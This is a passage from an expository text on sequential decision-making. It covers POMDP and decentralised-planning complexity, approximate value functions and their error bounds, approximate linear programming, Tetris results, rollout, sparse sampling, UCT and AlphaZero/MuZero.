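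A puzzle helps explain why hidden states make planning so hard. The decision maker and chance take turns setting the variables in a list of logical conditions. Before they start, chance secretly picks one condition, and the decision maker gets a reward at the end only if that condition holds. The process has few states, because each records only which condition chance picked, whose turn it is and whether the condition already holds. But the decision maker doesn't know which condition was picked, and so can guarantee the reward only by satisfying all of them, whatever chance does. Deciding whether this is possible is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

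If there are no observations, the problem is only NP-complete, because a plan is then a list of actions that a computer can guess and check. Both results leave open the remote possibility of a fast algorithm. The same paper shows that even with unlimited computing time beforehand, a controller that uses polynomial time and memory while it runs most likely can't follow an optimal policy.

With an infinite horizon, no algorithm can answer the question in general. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved this in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, for total rewards both with and without discounting, and the result does not depend on any unproven assumption. It follows from an older theorem about probabilistic finite automata, simple machines that read a string of symbols and move at random between a few states. No algorithm can always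 determine whether some string would lead such a machine to accept with a probability above a given threshold. Choosing a string is the same as choosing actions without seeing their effects, and there is no limit on how long the string may have to be.

This is less of a problem when rewards are discounted. With γ = 0.9 and rewards no larger than 10, everything after the 88th step is worth less than 0.01 in total. A planner could ignore those steps and get within 0.01 of the best value by a finite, though impractically long, search. However, no algorithm can always decide whether the best value exceeds an exact threshold, because the two may be too close for any cut-off to separate them. Limiting the policy's memory also helps. Rintanen shows that exponential time is enough to decide whether a policy of polynomial size achieves a given average reward.

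### Point-based solvers

Most possible beliefs never come up in practice. Pineau, Gordon and Thrun introduced point-based value iteration in 2003 to take advantage of this. The solver starts from the initial belief, simulates actions and observations, and collects a sample of the beliefs they lead to. It then computes values only at those beliefs.

To update one belief point, the solver builds a new line for each action. For each observation that could follow the action, it computes the next belief by Bayes' rule and finds the stored line that is highest at that belief. It combines these lines with the immediate reward to form the action's new line, then keeps only the new line that is highest at the original point. A thousand points therefore need at most a thousand lines, however many steps the plan covers.

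In the workshop with three steps left, the two points b = 0.44 and b = 0.10 are enough to find both lines, and so the exact values for every belief in between. Usually, sampling gives only approximate values. But if the stored lines start out as values of plans the decision maker could follow, later lines are too, so they never overstate the best value at any belief. The error depends on how well the sample covers the beliefs that matter. Together with other ways of using a problem's structure, sampling has produced good policies for some POMDPs with millions of states, though the worst cases are still just as hard.

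### Several decision makers with different information

Suppose one employee tests the items and another listens to the motor, and they can't talk to each other. Each has to decide whether to repair the machine without knowing what the other has noticed. Repairing it twice would waste money, but if neither repairs it, the machine might stay worn. They want the same thing, but a good choice for one depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other has observed.

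Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, use the term decentralised POMDP for a problem in which each agent receives its own observations and acts on its own history, but all agents share one reward. Examples include robot football teams and power grids with several controllers. The finite-horizon problem is NEXP-complete even with only two agents and a horizon shorter than the number of states, so it is provably intractable. If NEXP is larger than EXP, as most experts believe, even exponential time isn't enough in the worst case.

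The result still holds when the agents' combined observations reveal the exact state. A single controller with all those observations would face an ordinary MDP, which can be solved in polynomial time, so dividing the information among the agents is enough to make the problem hard.

A single decision maker can replace its history with a belief about the state, but an agent in a team must also consider what the others may have seen. With two possible observations and a horizon of 20, each agent has about a million possible histories, and a joint policy must specify an action for each one. A nondeterministic machine can guess a joint policy and check it in exponential time, so the problem is in NEXP.

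Bernstein and colleagues use a tiling puzzle to show that planning for agents who cannot share information is among the hardest problems in its complexity class. In the puzzle, a huge square grid must be covered with tiles so that neighbouring tiles match. If the grid has a million squares on each side, a location takes only 20 bits per coordinate to describe, but there are a trillion squares to tile. Each agent is privately given a location and must name the tile that belongs there. If the two locations are the same, the answers must agree, and if they are next to each other, the tiles must match. Neither agent knows the other's location, so they can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if they agreed on a correct tiling of the whole grid beforehand.

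Storing both locations in the state would take far too many states, so the process makes the agents repeat their locations bit by bit and compares them as they go. To deter wrong answers, it stores one bit of each location and penalises an agent that gets that bit wrong. Neither agent can tell which bit will be checked.

Communication can make the problem much easier. Bernstein and colleagues cite a tractable method by Hsu and Marcus (1982) for agents who share their information at every step, even with a one-step delay. Ooi and colleagues (1996) used dynamic programming for agents who share information only every K steps, but the number of states in their method grows doubly exponentially with K. Peshkin and colleagues (2000) did not try to find the best joint policy and instead used gradient methods, which improve a policy by small adjustments. These methods can guarantee at best a local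 optimum, a joint policy that no small adjustment would improve.

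## Approximating the value function

Many problems have too many states for a table of values, but similar states often have similar values. In Bellman's example, a machine that has made 57 items since its last inspection is probably worth about as much as one that has made 58. A planner can therefore replace the table with a formula that has a few adjustable numbers, called weights, and store only the weights. Chess programs have long evaluated positions this way.

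Choosing the weights is harder than ordinary curve fitting because there are no examples of the right answers to fit. Those answers are the optimal values, which nobody can observe without already knowing how to act optimally. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996) add in *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* that watching a badly run system doesn't help, because it doesn't show how good a state would be under better control. Approximate methods therefore adapt value iteration, policy iteration or the linear program, which all compute values from the model.

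### What an error in the values costs

A planner with an estimate V̂ of the optimal values V can act greedily by picking, in each state s, the action a with the largest r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V̂(s′). Suppose V̂ is within ε of V in every state. Let L be the greedy policy's largest loss compared with the best policy, and let s be the state where that loss occurs.

In s, the greedy action looks at least as good as the best action. Replacing V̂ with V changes each side of this comparison by at most γε. So taking the greedy action once, and acting optimally afterwards, loses at most 2γε. The greedy policy may go on making mistakes, but from the next state onwards it loses at most L, which discounting reduces to γL. Therefore

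L ≤ 2γε + γL, which gives L ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 198ε. Singh and Yee published this bound in 1994, and *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) extends it to decision makers who evaluate the next state's value with a risk measure instead of an average.

The loss in the workshop example can come close to this bound. With γ = 0.9, the true values are about 77.1 for a good machine and 64.4 for a worn one. If the estimate is 1.4 too low for the good machine and 1.4 too high for the worn one, running a worn machine looks slightly better than repairing it. The owner then never repairs it and loses 24.4 in state B, while the bound is 18 × 1.4 = 25.2. The small error leads to a large loss because the owner repeats the same mistake at every step. But an estimate that is 50 too low in both states still gives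 the optimal policy, since an equal error in every state doesn't affect the comparison between actions.

### Grouping states together

State aggregation divides the states into groups and stores one value per group. For Bellman's machine, dividing each of the six counts into ten bands would replace a trillion values with a million.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's version repeatedly picks a random state x from a group j and moves the group's value Wⱼ part of the way towards the right-hand side of the optimality equation:

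Wⱼ ← (1 − α) Wⱼ + α max { r(x, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | x, a) W(s′) }

Here α is a step size between 0 and 1, W(s′) is the value of the group that contains s′, and the maximum is over the actions available in x. The method needs rewards and transition probabilities only for the states it samples, but each action must lead to few enough next states to sum over.

If the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and every group keeps receiving updates, the values converge. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy prove that if the optimal values within each group differ by at most e, the converged values are within e/(1 − γ) of the optimal values, so the greedy policy loses at most 2γe/(1 − γ)². They also give an example that reaches both bounds.

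A bad grouping can make the right policy impossible to find. If the workshop's two states share a value W, repairing a worn machine appears to be worth −5 + 0.9W and running it 4 + 0.9W, so the planner never repairs it, whatever W is. Ideally, the planner would group states with similar optimal values, but it hasn't computed those values yet. The number of groups also grows exponentially with the number of features used to define them.

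### Linear features and a fit that diverges

A linear approximation needs only one weight per feature:

V̂(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_Kφ_K(s)

Each feature φ is a number that describes the state, such as the length of one queue. Fitted value iteration starts with some weights, computes the right-hand side of the optimality equation at a sample of states, and chooses new weights that fit the results, usually by least squares. It then repeats this with the new weights. Like aggregation, it needs the model only at the sampled states. When there are too many next states to list, a simulator can estimate the average over them.

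Tsitsiklis and Van Roy show that this method can fail even when the features can represent the optimal values exactly. In their example, state 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 always leads back to itself, and there are no rewards, so both values are 0. The single feature is 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2. With weight w, the estimates are w and 2w, which are correct when w = 0.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and w starts at 1. Both states lead to state 2, whose estimate is 2, so the right-hand side is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for both. Fitting w and 2w to these values by least squares gives w = 1.08. Each further round multiplies w by 1.08, so w is about 2,200 after 100 rounds. In general, each round multiplies w by 6γ/5, so the method diverges whenever γ is above 5/6.

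Ordinary value iteration converges because each sweep shrinks the largest error. In the example, the Bellman step reduces the largest error from 2 to 1.8, but the least-squares fit then raises it to 2.16. This can happen because least squares minimises the sum of the squared errors rather than the largest error.

Whether the method converges depends on which states are used for the fit. Fitting only at state 1 multiplies w by 1.8 in each round, but fitting only at state 2 multiplies it by 0.9, so w converges to the right answer. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy give a general condition for convergence. The planner picks as many representative states as there are features, with linearly independent feature vectors, and matches the right-hand side exactly at those states. The method converges if every other state's feature vector is a weighted combination of the representatives' feature vectors, with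 the absolute values of the weights adding up to at most some fixed number below 1/γ. Interpolating between the points of a grid meets this condition, because an average of several errors can't be larger than the largest of them.

When the policy is fixed, the planner can instead weight each state in the fit by how often the policy visits it in the long run. In the example, the process stays in state 2 forever, so all the weight goes there and the estimates converge. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (2026) shows that the error is then at most 1/(1 − γ) times that of the best linear fit, if errors are averaged with the same weights. This guarantee is for evaluating one policy, but a planner looking for a better policy keeps changing which states it visits.

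### Errors over many rounds

Suppose each round of value iteration adds an error of at most ε. The next round multiplies the old error by γ and adds a new one, so in the long run the total is at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ). Putting this into the bound for greedy policies gives a loss of at most

2γε/(1 − γ)²

in the limit, which is 19,800ε at γ = 0.99.

Approximate policy iteration has the same limit. It estimates each policy's values, often by fitting a linear function to simulated returns, whereas Howard's method computes them exactly. The evaluation needs only a simulator, but the greedy step needs the model or further simulations to compare actions. Unlike Howard's method, approximate policy iteration can cycle through several policies forever. Bertsekas (2011) surveys evaluation methods and notes that aggregation has favourable error bounds.

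The limit cannot be improved without changing the algorithms. In *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, Scherrer and Lesner (2012) consider a chain of states numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In each state above 1, the decision maker can move down one state without penalty or stay and incur a penalty, so the best policy always moves. They put an error of −ε at one state and +ε at the next, and shift this pair up by one state in every round. These errors accumulate so that, in one state, staying looks as good as moving. A policy that chooses to stay there incurs the penalty forever, and its loss approaches 2γε/(1 − γ)² as the number of rounds grows. Errors in a real problem would rarely combine this badly.

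Scherrer and Lesner also found a simple way to improve the guarantee. After many rounds of value iteration, the estimate is roughly the value of using the newest greedy policy for one step, the previous one for the next step, and so on. It can be far from the value of using the newest policy forever. They therefore cycle through the last m policies, newest first. At γ = 0.99, cycling through 100 policies reduces the limit from 19,800ε to about 312ε, and cycling through all the policies computed so far brings it close to 198ε. The planner has to store all these policies or the estimates behind them. *Tight Performance Bounds for Approximate Modified Policy Iteration with Non-Stationary Policies* (Lesner and Scherrer, 2013) extends the idea to a family of algorithms that includes both value iteration and policy iteration.

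*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) splits the error of fitted methods into three parts. The error from the starting guess shrinks by a factor of γ in each round, and the sampling error shrinks with the inverse square root of the sample size. More rounds or samples don't reduce the error from features that can't represent the values, which the bound multiplies by 1/(1 − γ)².

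The same survey compares fitted value iteration with fitted Q-iteration, which estimates a value for each action in each state. Q-iteration can learn from recorded steps and choose actions without a model, but it has to represent more values. On a standard model of economic growth, fitted value iteration reached an error of 0.001, while fitted Q-iteration stopped improving at 1.65 because the features could not represent the values of individual actions.

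When the objective is the long-run average reward, no discount factor shrinks earlier errors. In the bound from *Finite-Time Bounds for Average-Reward Fitted Q-Iteration* (2025), the contribution of the starting error falls as 1/K after K rounds, but that of the approximation errors grows as K. Extra rounds can therefore weaken the guarantee unless each round is also more accurate. For discounted problems where each action is itself a function, *Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions* (2026) gives a condition, called stable propagation, that keeps the accumulated error bounded however many rounds are run. *Physics-informed approach for exploratory Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations via policy iterations* (2025) proves that errors stay bounded in a continuous-time form of policy iteration.

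### The approximate linear program

The linear programming approach doesn't need repeated fits. In 1985, Schweitzer and Seidmann proposed replacing the unknown values in the exact linear program with a linear combination of features:

minimise Σ c(s) V̂(s)

subject to V̂(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V̂(s′) for every state s and action a

The unknowns are now the K weights in V̂. The positive numbers c(s) add up to 1 and determine how much an error in each state counts.

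De Farias and Van Roy, in *The Linear Programming Approach to Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2003), proved the first error bound for this program. If one of the features is constant and some choice of weights gives an estimate within ε of the optimal value in every state, then the program's estimate has an average error, weighted by c, of at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

The proof depends on the constant feature. The best estimate may break some constraints, but by at most (1 + γ)ε. Adding a constant k to the estimate raises the left-hand side of each constraint by k and the right-hand side by only γk, so k = (1 + γ)ε/(1 − γ) is enough to satisfy them all. The raised estimate is within ε + k = 2ε/(1 − γ) of the optimal values. Every estimate that meets the constraints is at least as large as the optimal values, so minimising its weighted sum also minimises its weighted error. The program's solution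 is therefore at least as accurate, by this measure, as the raised estimate.

Any positive c gives the same answer in the exact program, but the choice matters in the approximate one because a better fit in some states can mean a worse fit in others. De Farias and Van Roy prove that the greedy policy's expected loss is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the approximation's average error over the states that this policy visits, with later visits discounted. The weights c should therefore match those visits, but the policy is available only after the program is solved. One remedy is to solve the program several times, adjusting c each time. *Dual-Based Weight Selection for Approximate Linear Programming* (2026) addresses the same problem, with applications in services and healthcare, and criticises earlier work for lacking proofs of convergence and being hard to use with many actions.

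The program still has a constraint for every action in every state. A common solution is to keep only a random sample of the constraints. *Adaptive Resolving Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximations* (2025) restates a 2004 theorem by de Farias and Van Roy in which the required sample size depends on the desired accuracy and confidence, not on the number of states. But the sampling distribution matters, and the ideal one may depend on the optimal policy.

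De Farias and Van Roy, in *Approximate Dynamic Programming via Linear Programming*, tested the approach on a network of eight queues. They used polynomial features of the queue lengths, which gave 47 weights, and sampled 5,000 states. In a 50-million-step simulation, their policy averaged over 10% fewer jobs waiting or in service than the next-best rule, which always served the job closest to leaving the network. They also derived an error bound that allows larger errors in states with long queues, which are rare when the system is stable. For some queueing networks, this bound doesn't get worse as the number of queues grows.

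The planner can also build better features between solutions. Fathi and Lee (2026), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming with Basis Function Learning*, solve the program, apply the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation to the value estimate, add the result as a new feature and solve again. If the program includes all the constraints, the estimates converge to the optimal values.

For larger problems, Fathi and Lee sample the constraints. In their largest queueing test, a controller decides which of ten classes of customers to admit to 100 servers, a problem with about 47 trillion states. Their bound on the relative error averaged about 0.00002, compared with at least 0.9 for fixed or random features. But they computed this bound using a selected set of states, and they acknowledge that a small error on those states doesn't guarantee a small error on all states.

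### Neural networks

A neural network can learn its own features from a raw description of the state. A typical method takes a sampled step from s to s′ after action a with reward r, and adjusts the network's weights slightly to bring its estimate Q(s, a) closer to

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the next actions a′. This needs only a simulator or a record of past steps. Deep Q-networks, which Mnih and colleagues introduced in 2015, use this rule with a store of past steps and an older copy of the network to compute the target.

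The bound for greedy policies applies wherever the estimate came from, but usually nobody can tell how large ε is for a neural network. In 1996, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy cited Gerald Tesauro's world-class backgammon program as a success but admitted that theory had little to offer on such networks. Thirty years later, Fathi and Lee write that methods based on large networks still often lack convergence guarantees. Tesauro's program played better with some hand-made features than with the raw board alone. Many strong programs combine a learned value function with lookahead from the current state.

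### Tetris as a test case

In Tetris, pieces of seven shapes fall one at a time onto a board 10 squares wide and 20 high, and the player chooses where each one lands. Full rows disappear, and the game ends when there is no room for another piece. A state consists of the arrangement of the board and the falling piece, so there are about 10⁶¹ states. The score is usually the number of rows cleared.

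Most Tetris programs rate each placement by a linear combination of features, such as the heights of the columns and the number of holes, and choose the placement with the highest rating. They differ mainly in their features and in how they find the weights. Most of the scores below come from the review of earlier work in *Approximate Dynamic Programming Finally Performs Well in the Game of Tetris* (Gabillon, Ghavamzadeh and Scherrer, 2013).

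| Year | Method | Features | Rows cleared per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | aggregation | 2 | 32 |
| 1996 | λ-policy iteration | 22 | 3,200 |
| 2001 | policy gradient | 22 | 6,800 |
| 2003 | weights tuned by hand | 6 | 5 million |
| 2006 | approximate linear program | 22 | 4,700 |
| 2006 | cross-entropy search | 22 | 350,000 |
| 2009 | cross-entropy search | 9 | 35 million |
| 2013 | classification-based policy iteration | 9 | 51 million |

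Small differences in this table mean little because the rules for ending the game varied. Algorta and Şimşek (2019), in *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning*, report that the hand-tuned program cleared only 660,000 rows in a version where the game ends sooner. Thiery and Scherrer, in *Improvements on Learning Tetris with Cross-Entropy*, report that the method that cleared 35 million rows under simplified rules cleared about 910,000 under the original rules.

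The score of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's aggregation program depended heavily on which states it sampled. It cleared 32 rows when the states came from games played by a simple hand-written program, which itself averaged 31, but only 11 when they generated boards at random.

The most informative comparison is between methods that used the same 22 features. *Approximate Dynamic Programming via a Smoothed Linear Program* (2009) notes that researchers had used these features with several algorithms. The 1996 program used λ-policy iteration, which *Performance Bounds for Lambda Policy Iteration* (2007) describes as a generalisation of value iteration and policy iteration. This program and the approximate linear program both tried to fit the value function, and cleared a few thousand rows. Cross-entropy search cleared 350,000 with the same features, so there were good weights that the value-based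 methods had failed to find.

Cross-entropy search looks for a good policy directly, without estimating values. It draws many sets of weights at random, plays games with each, keeps the best-scoring sets (the top tenth, for example), and draws the next sets from a distribution centred on their average. A policy only needs to rank the placements correctly, whereas a value function has to predict how many rows the player will clear in the rest of the game. But searching over policies isn't always better. The policy gradient method also does this, by small adjustments, and it cleared only 6,800 rows.

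Gabillon and colleagues tested the idea that good Tetris policies are easier to represent than their values. Their classification-based method plays a few moves from sampled boards to estimate how good each placement is. Without playing more games, it then looks for a policy whose choices lose as little as possible by those estimates. On the full board, the method averaged 21 million rows across 100 training runs, compared with 20 million for cross-entropy search, and used about a sixth as many simulated moves. The best single policy averaged 51 million rows, while λ-policy iteration reached only 2,500.

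Value estimates were still useful as part of another method. On a smaller, 10-by-10 board, the classification-based method cleared 4,300 rows when it used a fitted value function to evaluate the boards at the end of its short simulations, and 3,400 without one. The choice of features also affected the results. With the older set of 22 features, cross-entropy search cleared about 500 rows on the small board and λ-policy iteration cleared 350, a much narrower gap than on the full board.

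Gabillon and colleagues achieved these results partly by taking their training boards from games played by an already excellent program. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, accepted that the usual features suited policies better than values, but objected that the paper didn't explain why this was so or how to design better features. *Bitboard version of Tetris AI* (2026) still uses features from the hand-tuned program and its 2009 successor, and also favours methods that adjust the policy directly.

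## Planning ahead from the current state

A decision maker in the middle of a task needs only the next action. Chess players study the position on the board, make a move, and think again once the opponent has answered, rather than working out a reply to every possible position before the game. A planner can work the same way, without ever storing values or actions for states that don't come up.

Such a planner still follows a policy, because its calculation would give an action for any starting state. The relevant computing time is then the time per decision, not the time to solve the whole problem.

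### Receding-horizon control

In receding-horizon control, the planner finds the best plan for the next H steps, takes only the first action, observes the new state and plans another H steps from there. It therefore always acts as if H steps remained.

If H is too small, the planner can repeat the same mistake forever. In the undiscounted workshop example, repairing a worn machine was worthwhile only with at least three steps left, so a planner with H = 2 never repairs it and ends up earning 4 per step. With H = 3, it repairs the machine every time and earns 7.5 per step on average.

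Besides using a longer horizon, the planner can add an estimate of the value of the state where each plan ends, as chess programs do. Each extra step of lookahead multiplies the effect of an error in that estimate by γ. When the two value estimates are off by 1.4 in opposite directions, one-step lookahead never repairs the machine, but two-step lookahead does. A designer can also add rewards for useful intermediate steps, so that a short search can find them.

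Exact lookahead takes a lot of computation when outcomes are random, because the plan must cover every state that might come next. With two actions and 1,000 possible next states for each, there are 8 billion possible sequences of actions and states over three steps.

### Rollout

Rollout needs a simulator and a base policy, which is any policy the planner can already follow. For each action available now, the planner runs many simulations that take that action once and follow the base policy afterwards. It then averages each action's returns and takes the action with the highest average. *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (Silver and Veness) describes the simplest version, in which the base policy picks actions at random.

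If the simulations give exact averages, using rollout for one step and the base policy afterwards is at least as good as using the base policy throughout, because the base policy's action is among those compared. The same comparison applies in the next state, so two steps of rollout are at least as good as one, and so on for any number of steps. With discounting, rewards after n steps matter less and less as n grows, so using rollout at every step is no worse than the base policy from any state.

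Rollout performs one round of Howard's policy iteration, but only in the states the planner visits. In the workshop with γ = 0.9 and a base policy of never repairing, rollout switches to repairing the worn machine, as policy iteration did, because one repair is worth 50.3 and running the worn machine is worth 40. It repeats this comparison each time the machine wears out, so it repairs every time, which is the optimal policy.

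With too few simulations, rollout can do worse than its base policy. A single simulated repair has a return of only 36.4 if the machine wears out after its first run, which happens one time in five. The owner would then wrongly leave the machine worn. Averaging 100 simulations reduces the typical error to about 1.2, much smaller than the gap of 10.3 between the two actions. By the same reasoning as for greedy policies, if every average is within ε of the true average, rollout loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) compared with its base policy.

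Rollout also considers only one departure from the base policy at a time. Suppose a repair took two visits from a mechanic, and the machine stayed worn after the first. If the base policy never calls the mechanic, a single visit adds cost without fixing the machine, so rollout never calls the mechanic either. Finding out whether two visits are worth the cost requires a search over sequences of actions.

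### Sparse sampling

*A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2001) showed how to search over sequences without listing every possible next state. The planner runs the simulator C times for each action from the current state, then does the same from each sampled state, down to depth H. It then works backwards from the leaves, which are given a value of 0 or an estimate. The value of an action is its reward plus γ times the average value of its C sampled next states, and the value of a state is that of its best action.

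With k actions, the tree has (kC)ᴴ leaves however many states the problem has, so the method works even if there are infinitely many. The planner uses the samples only to estimate the average value of the next states, so it doesn't matter that ten samples are too few to show how a million possible next states are distributed. As with Rust's random algorithm, the accuracy of that average depends mainly on the sample size.

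Sampling errors accumulate over the levels of the tree, just as errors in value iteration accumulate over its rounds. If sampling adds an error of at most λ to each average, these errors add up to at most γλ/(1 − γ), while the error at the leaves shrinks by a factor of γ per level.

The amount of computation grows exponentially with depth. Two actions with ten samples each give every node 20 children, so a tree of depth ten has 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, leaves. Ten steps is a short horizon at γ = 0.9, because about 35% of the total weight in the discounted return comes after the tenth step. For two actions, γ = 0.9 and rewards no larger than 1, the guarantee of being within 1 of the optimal value requires a depth of 79 and about 55 billion samples per action at each node, which gives a tree with around 10⁸⁷⁰ leaves.

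Kearns and colleagues suggest taking fewer samples deeper in the tree, where discounting makes errors matter less. This can reduce the running time to its square root. They also suggest merging copies of the same state at the same depth, which would leave at most two nodes per level in the workshop.

However, Kearns and colleagues prove that when a planner learns about the problem only through a simulator, its running time must grow exponentially with the horizon unless the problem has some helpful structure. Their example is a binary tree of depth H in which a single randomly chosen leaf has a reward. The simulator returns nothing useful until the planner tries that leaf, so finding it takes on the order of 2ᴴ calls.

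### Monte Carlo tree search

Sparse sampling uses as much computation on bad actions as on promising ones. If a planner could rule out half the actions at every level of a tree of depth D, it would cut the work by a factor of 2ᴰ. Kocsis and Szepesvári use this argument in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* to motivate UCT, the best-known form of Monte Carlo tree search.

UCT grows its tree one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts at the current state and follows the tree down, choosing actions by a formula. When it leaves the tree, it adds a new node and estimates that node's value, often by a rollout with random actions. The return then updates the averages of all the actions along the path. When time runs out, the planner takes the action with the best average.

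The formula treats each node as a separate multi-armed bandit, with the actions as arms. In state s, it selects the action a with the largest

Q(s, a) + c √(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the average return so far after taking a in s, N(s) is the number of visits to s, and N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried a there. The constant c sets how much the search explores. The second term is a bonus for actions the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as the search tries an action and grows slowly while the search tries others, so the search eventually tries every action again.

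A small game shows the formula at work. A player can stop or continue, up to three times. Stopping at the first opportunity pays 2/3, stopping at the second pays 1/3 and stopping at the third pays 0, but continuing all three times pays 1. Let c = √2, and let UCT try each action once before using the formula, starting with stopping. These are the scores of the two actions at the first step:

| Try | Score for stopping | Score for continuing | What UCT does | Return |
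|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | untried | untried | stops | 0.67 |
| 2 | tried once | untried | continues, then stops | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1.84 | 1.51 | stops | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.71 | 1.82 | continues twice, then stops | 0 |
| 5 | 1.84 | 1.34 | stops | 0.67 |

Before the fourth try, for example, UCT has stopped at the first step twice and continued once. Stopping scores 2/3 + √(2 ln 3 / 2), or about 1.71, and continuing scores 1/3 + √(2 ln 3 / 1), or about 1.82. The bonus makes UCT continue even though stopping has the higher average. That try returns 0, which lowers the average for continuing to 0.17, so UCT stops on the next three tries. It first finds the return of 1 on its 12th try, although the game has only four possible outcomes.

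Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that, with a finite horizon and suitable bonuses, the probability of choosing a wrong action at the root falls to zero as the number of simulations grows. They also tested UCT on random two-player game trees, averaging over 200 trees with 200 runs on each. The number of simulations needed to find the right move grew roughly as the square root of the number of leaves. Alpha-beta search, the standard method in chess programs at the time, does about as well by skipping branches that can't affect the choice. Uniform sampling did much worse and kept choosing wrong moves at a substantial rate.

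### How UCT can be misled

The small game comes from *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007), which uses a longer version to show how badly UCT can fail. In the longer version, the player can continue up to D times, and stopping one step later lowers the reward by 1/D. The player gets a reward of 1 only by continuing all D times.

Until UCT has found that payoff, every return from continuing is at least 1/D lower than the payoff for stopping now. UCT therefore continues only if the bonus makes up the difference. If it has reached some step N times and continued from it n times, this requires

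√(2 ln N / n) ≥ 1/D, and so N ≥ e^(n/(2D²))

The n simulations that continue each visit the next step, where the same inequality holds. So once the numbers are large enough, the number of visits needed at each step is exponential in the number needed at the next. This gives a tower of exponentials whose height grows with D.

*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrected the 2007 proof, which contained a mistake for returns between 0 and 1. By its inequalities, UCT needs more than 10⁷⁵⁰⁰ tries to find the best outcome at depth D = 16. A full binary tree of that depth has 65,536 leaves, which a computer could check one by one in well under a second.

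UCT fails here because its score is not a true upper bound on an action's value. The usual bandit analysis assumes that each arm's payoff distribution stays the same, but in a tree the payoff from an action depends on how well the search plays further down, so early returns can be a poor estimate of the action's value. Coquelin and Munos analysed a version with much larger bonuses near the root, which avoids the tower of exponentials. But it samples the actions almost evenly for a time that is exponential in the depth, even when one branch is obviously better.

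The guarantee that UCT eventually finds the best action is thus a poor guide to how well it will do in the next minute. Real problems rarely mislead the search at every step, and in a problem without chance, the planner could avoid revisiting finished branches. Still, Domshlak and Feldman argue in *To UCT, or not to UCT?* that UCT is unlikely to be the best choice for online decisions. One reason for doubt is that its formula comes from bandit problems in which every bad pull costs money. Bad simulated actions use only computing time, so a planner can explore more as long as its final choice is good.

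### AlphaZero and MuZero

In 2017 the AI laboratory DeepMind combined tree search with a neural network in AlphaZero, a program for chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a network with two outputs for any position: a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's outcome. The estimate replaces the random rollout at a new node, and the probabilities guide the search. In each position, the search selects the move with the largest

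Q(s, a) + c P(s, a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

where P(s, a) is the network's probability for the move. After 100 visits to a position, with c = 1.25, an untried move with a probability of 0.3 has a bonus of 3.75. One with a probability of 0.001 has a bonus of about 0.01, so the search may never try it.

AlphaZero trained by playing against itself, starting from random play and given only the rules. It ran 800 simulations for each move, which usually produced a better choice than the network's probabilities alone. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's choices and to predict the winner, which improved later searches. This is a form of approximate policy iteration in which tree search improves the policy and the network stores the improvement.

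AlphaZero played 100 games in each of three matches, with one minute per move:

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, trained for three days | 60 | – | 40 |

The champion programs Stockfish and Elmo used alpha-beta search. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, but made up for this by choosing more carefully which positions to examine. However, the two programs ran on very different hardware. AlphaZero played on four of Google's specialised TPU chips, while Stockfish used 64 processor threads, and AlphaZero's training used 5,000 TPUs just to generate games. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to be both general and strong, because the earlier champions relied on methods built for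 one game.

AlphaZero's formula can misdirect the search in the same way as UCT's. Orseau and Munos consider a network that always gives both actions the same probability. With a chain of 20 steps and a typical setting of c, their inequalities imply that the search needs more than 10¹⁰⁰ tries. A network that had learned to favour continuing would avoid this, so the search depends heavily on good move probabilities.

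MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, could search without knowing the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how it turned its observations into a list of numbers and used a learned function to predict how each action would change that list and what reward would follow. It was trained only to predict the right rewards, values and actions over five imagined steps. The numbers didn't have to describe the board or the screen, so the model could leave out details that didn't affect its decisions.

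MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. On 57 Atari video games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, compared with 1,921% for the best earlier program, which didn't plan ahead.

The benefit of search depended on the game. In Go, MuZero kept getting stronger as its search time rose from the 0.1 seconds per move used in training to ten seconds. In the Atari games, the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations, and MuZero played well even when it followed the network's policy with hardly any search. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model was less accurate for the Atari games, and that the network had already learned much of what the search could add.

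The search mattered more during training. On the game Ms. Pac-Man, a version of the program that learned action values directly, without search, improved more slowly and reached a much lower final score.

### Planning with hidden states

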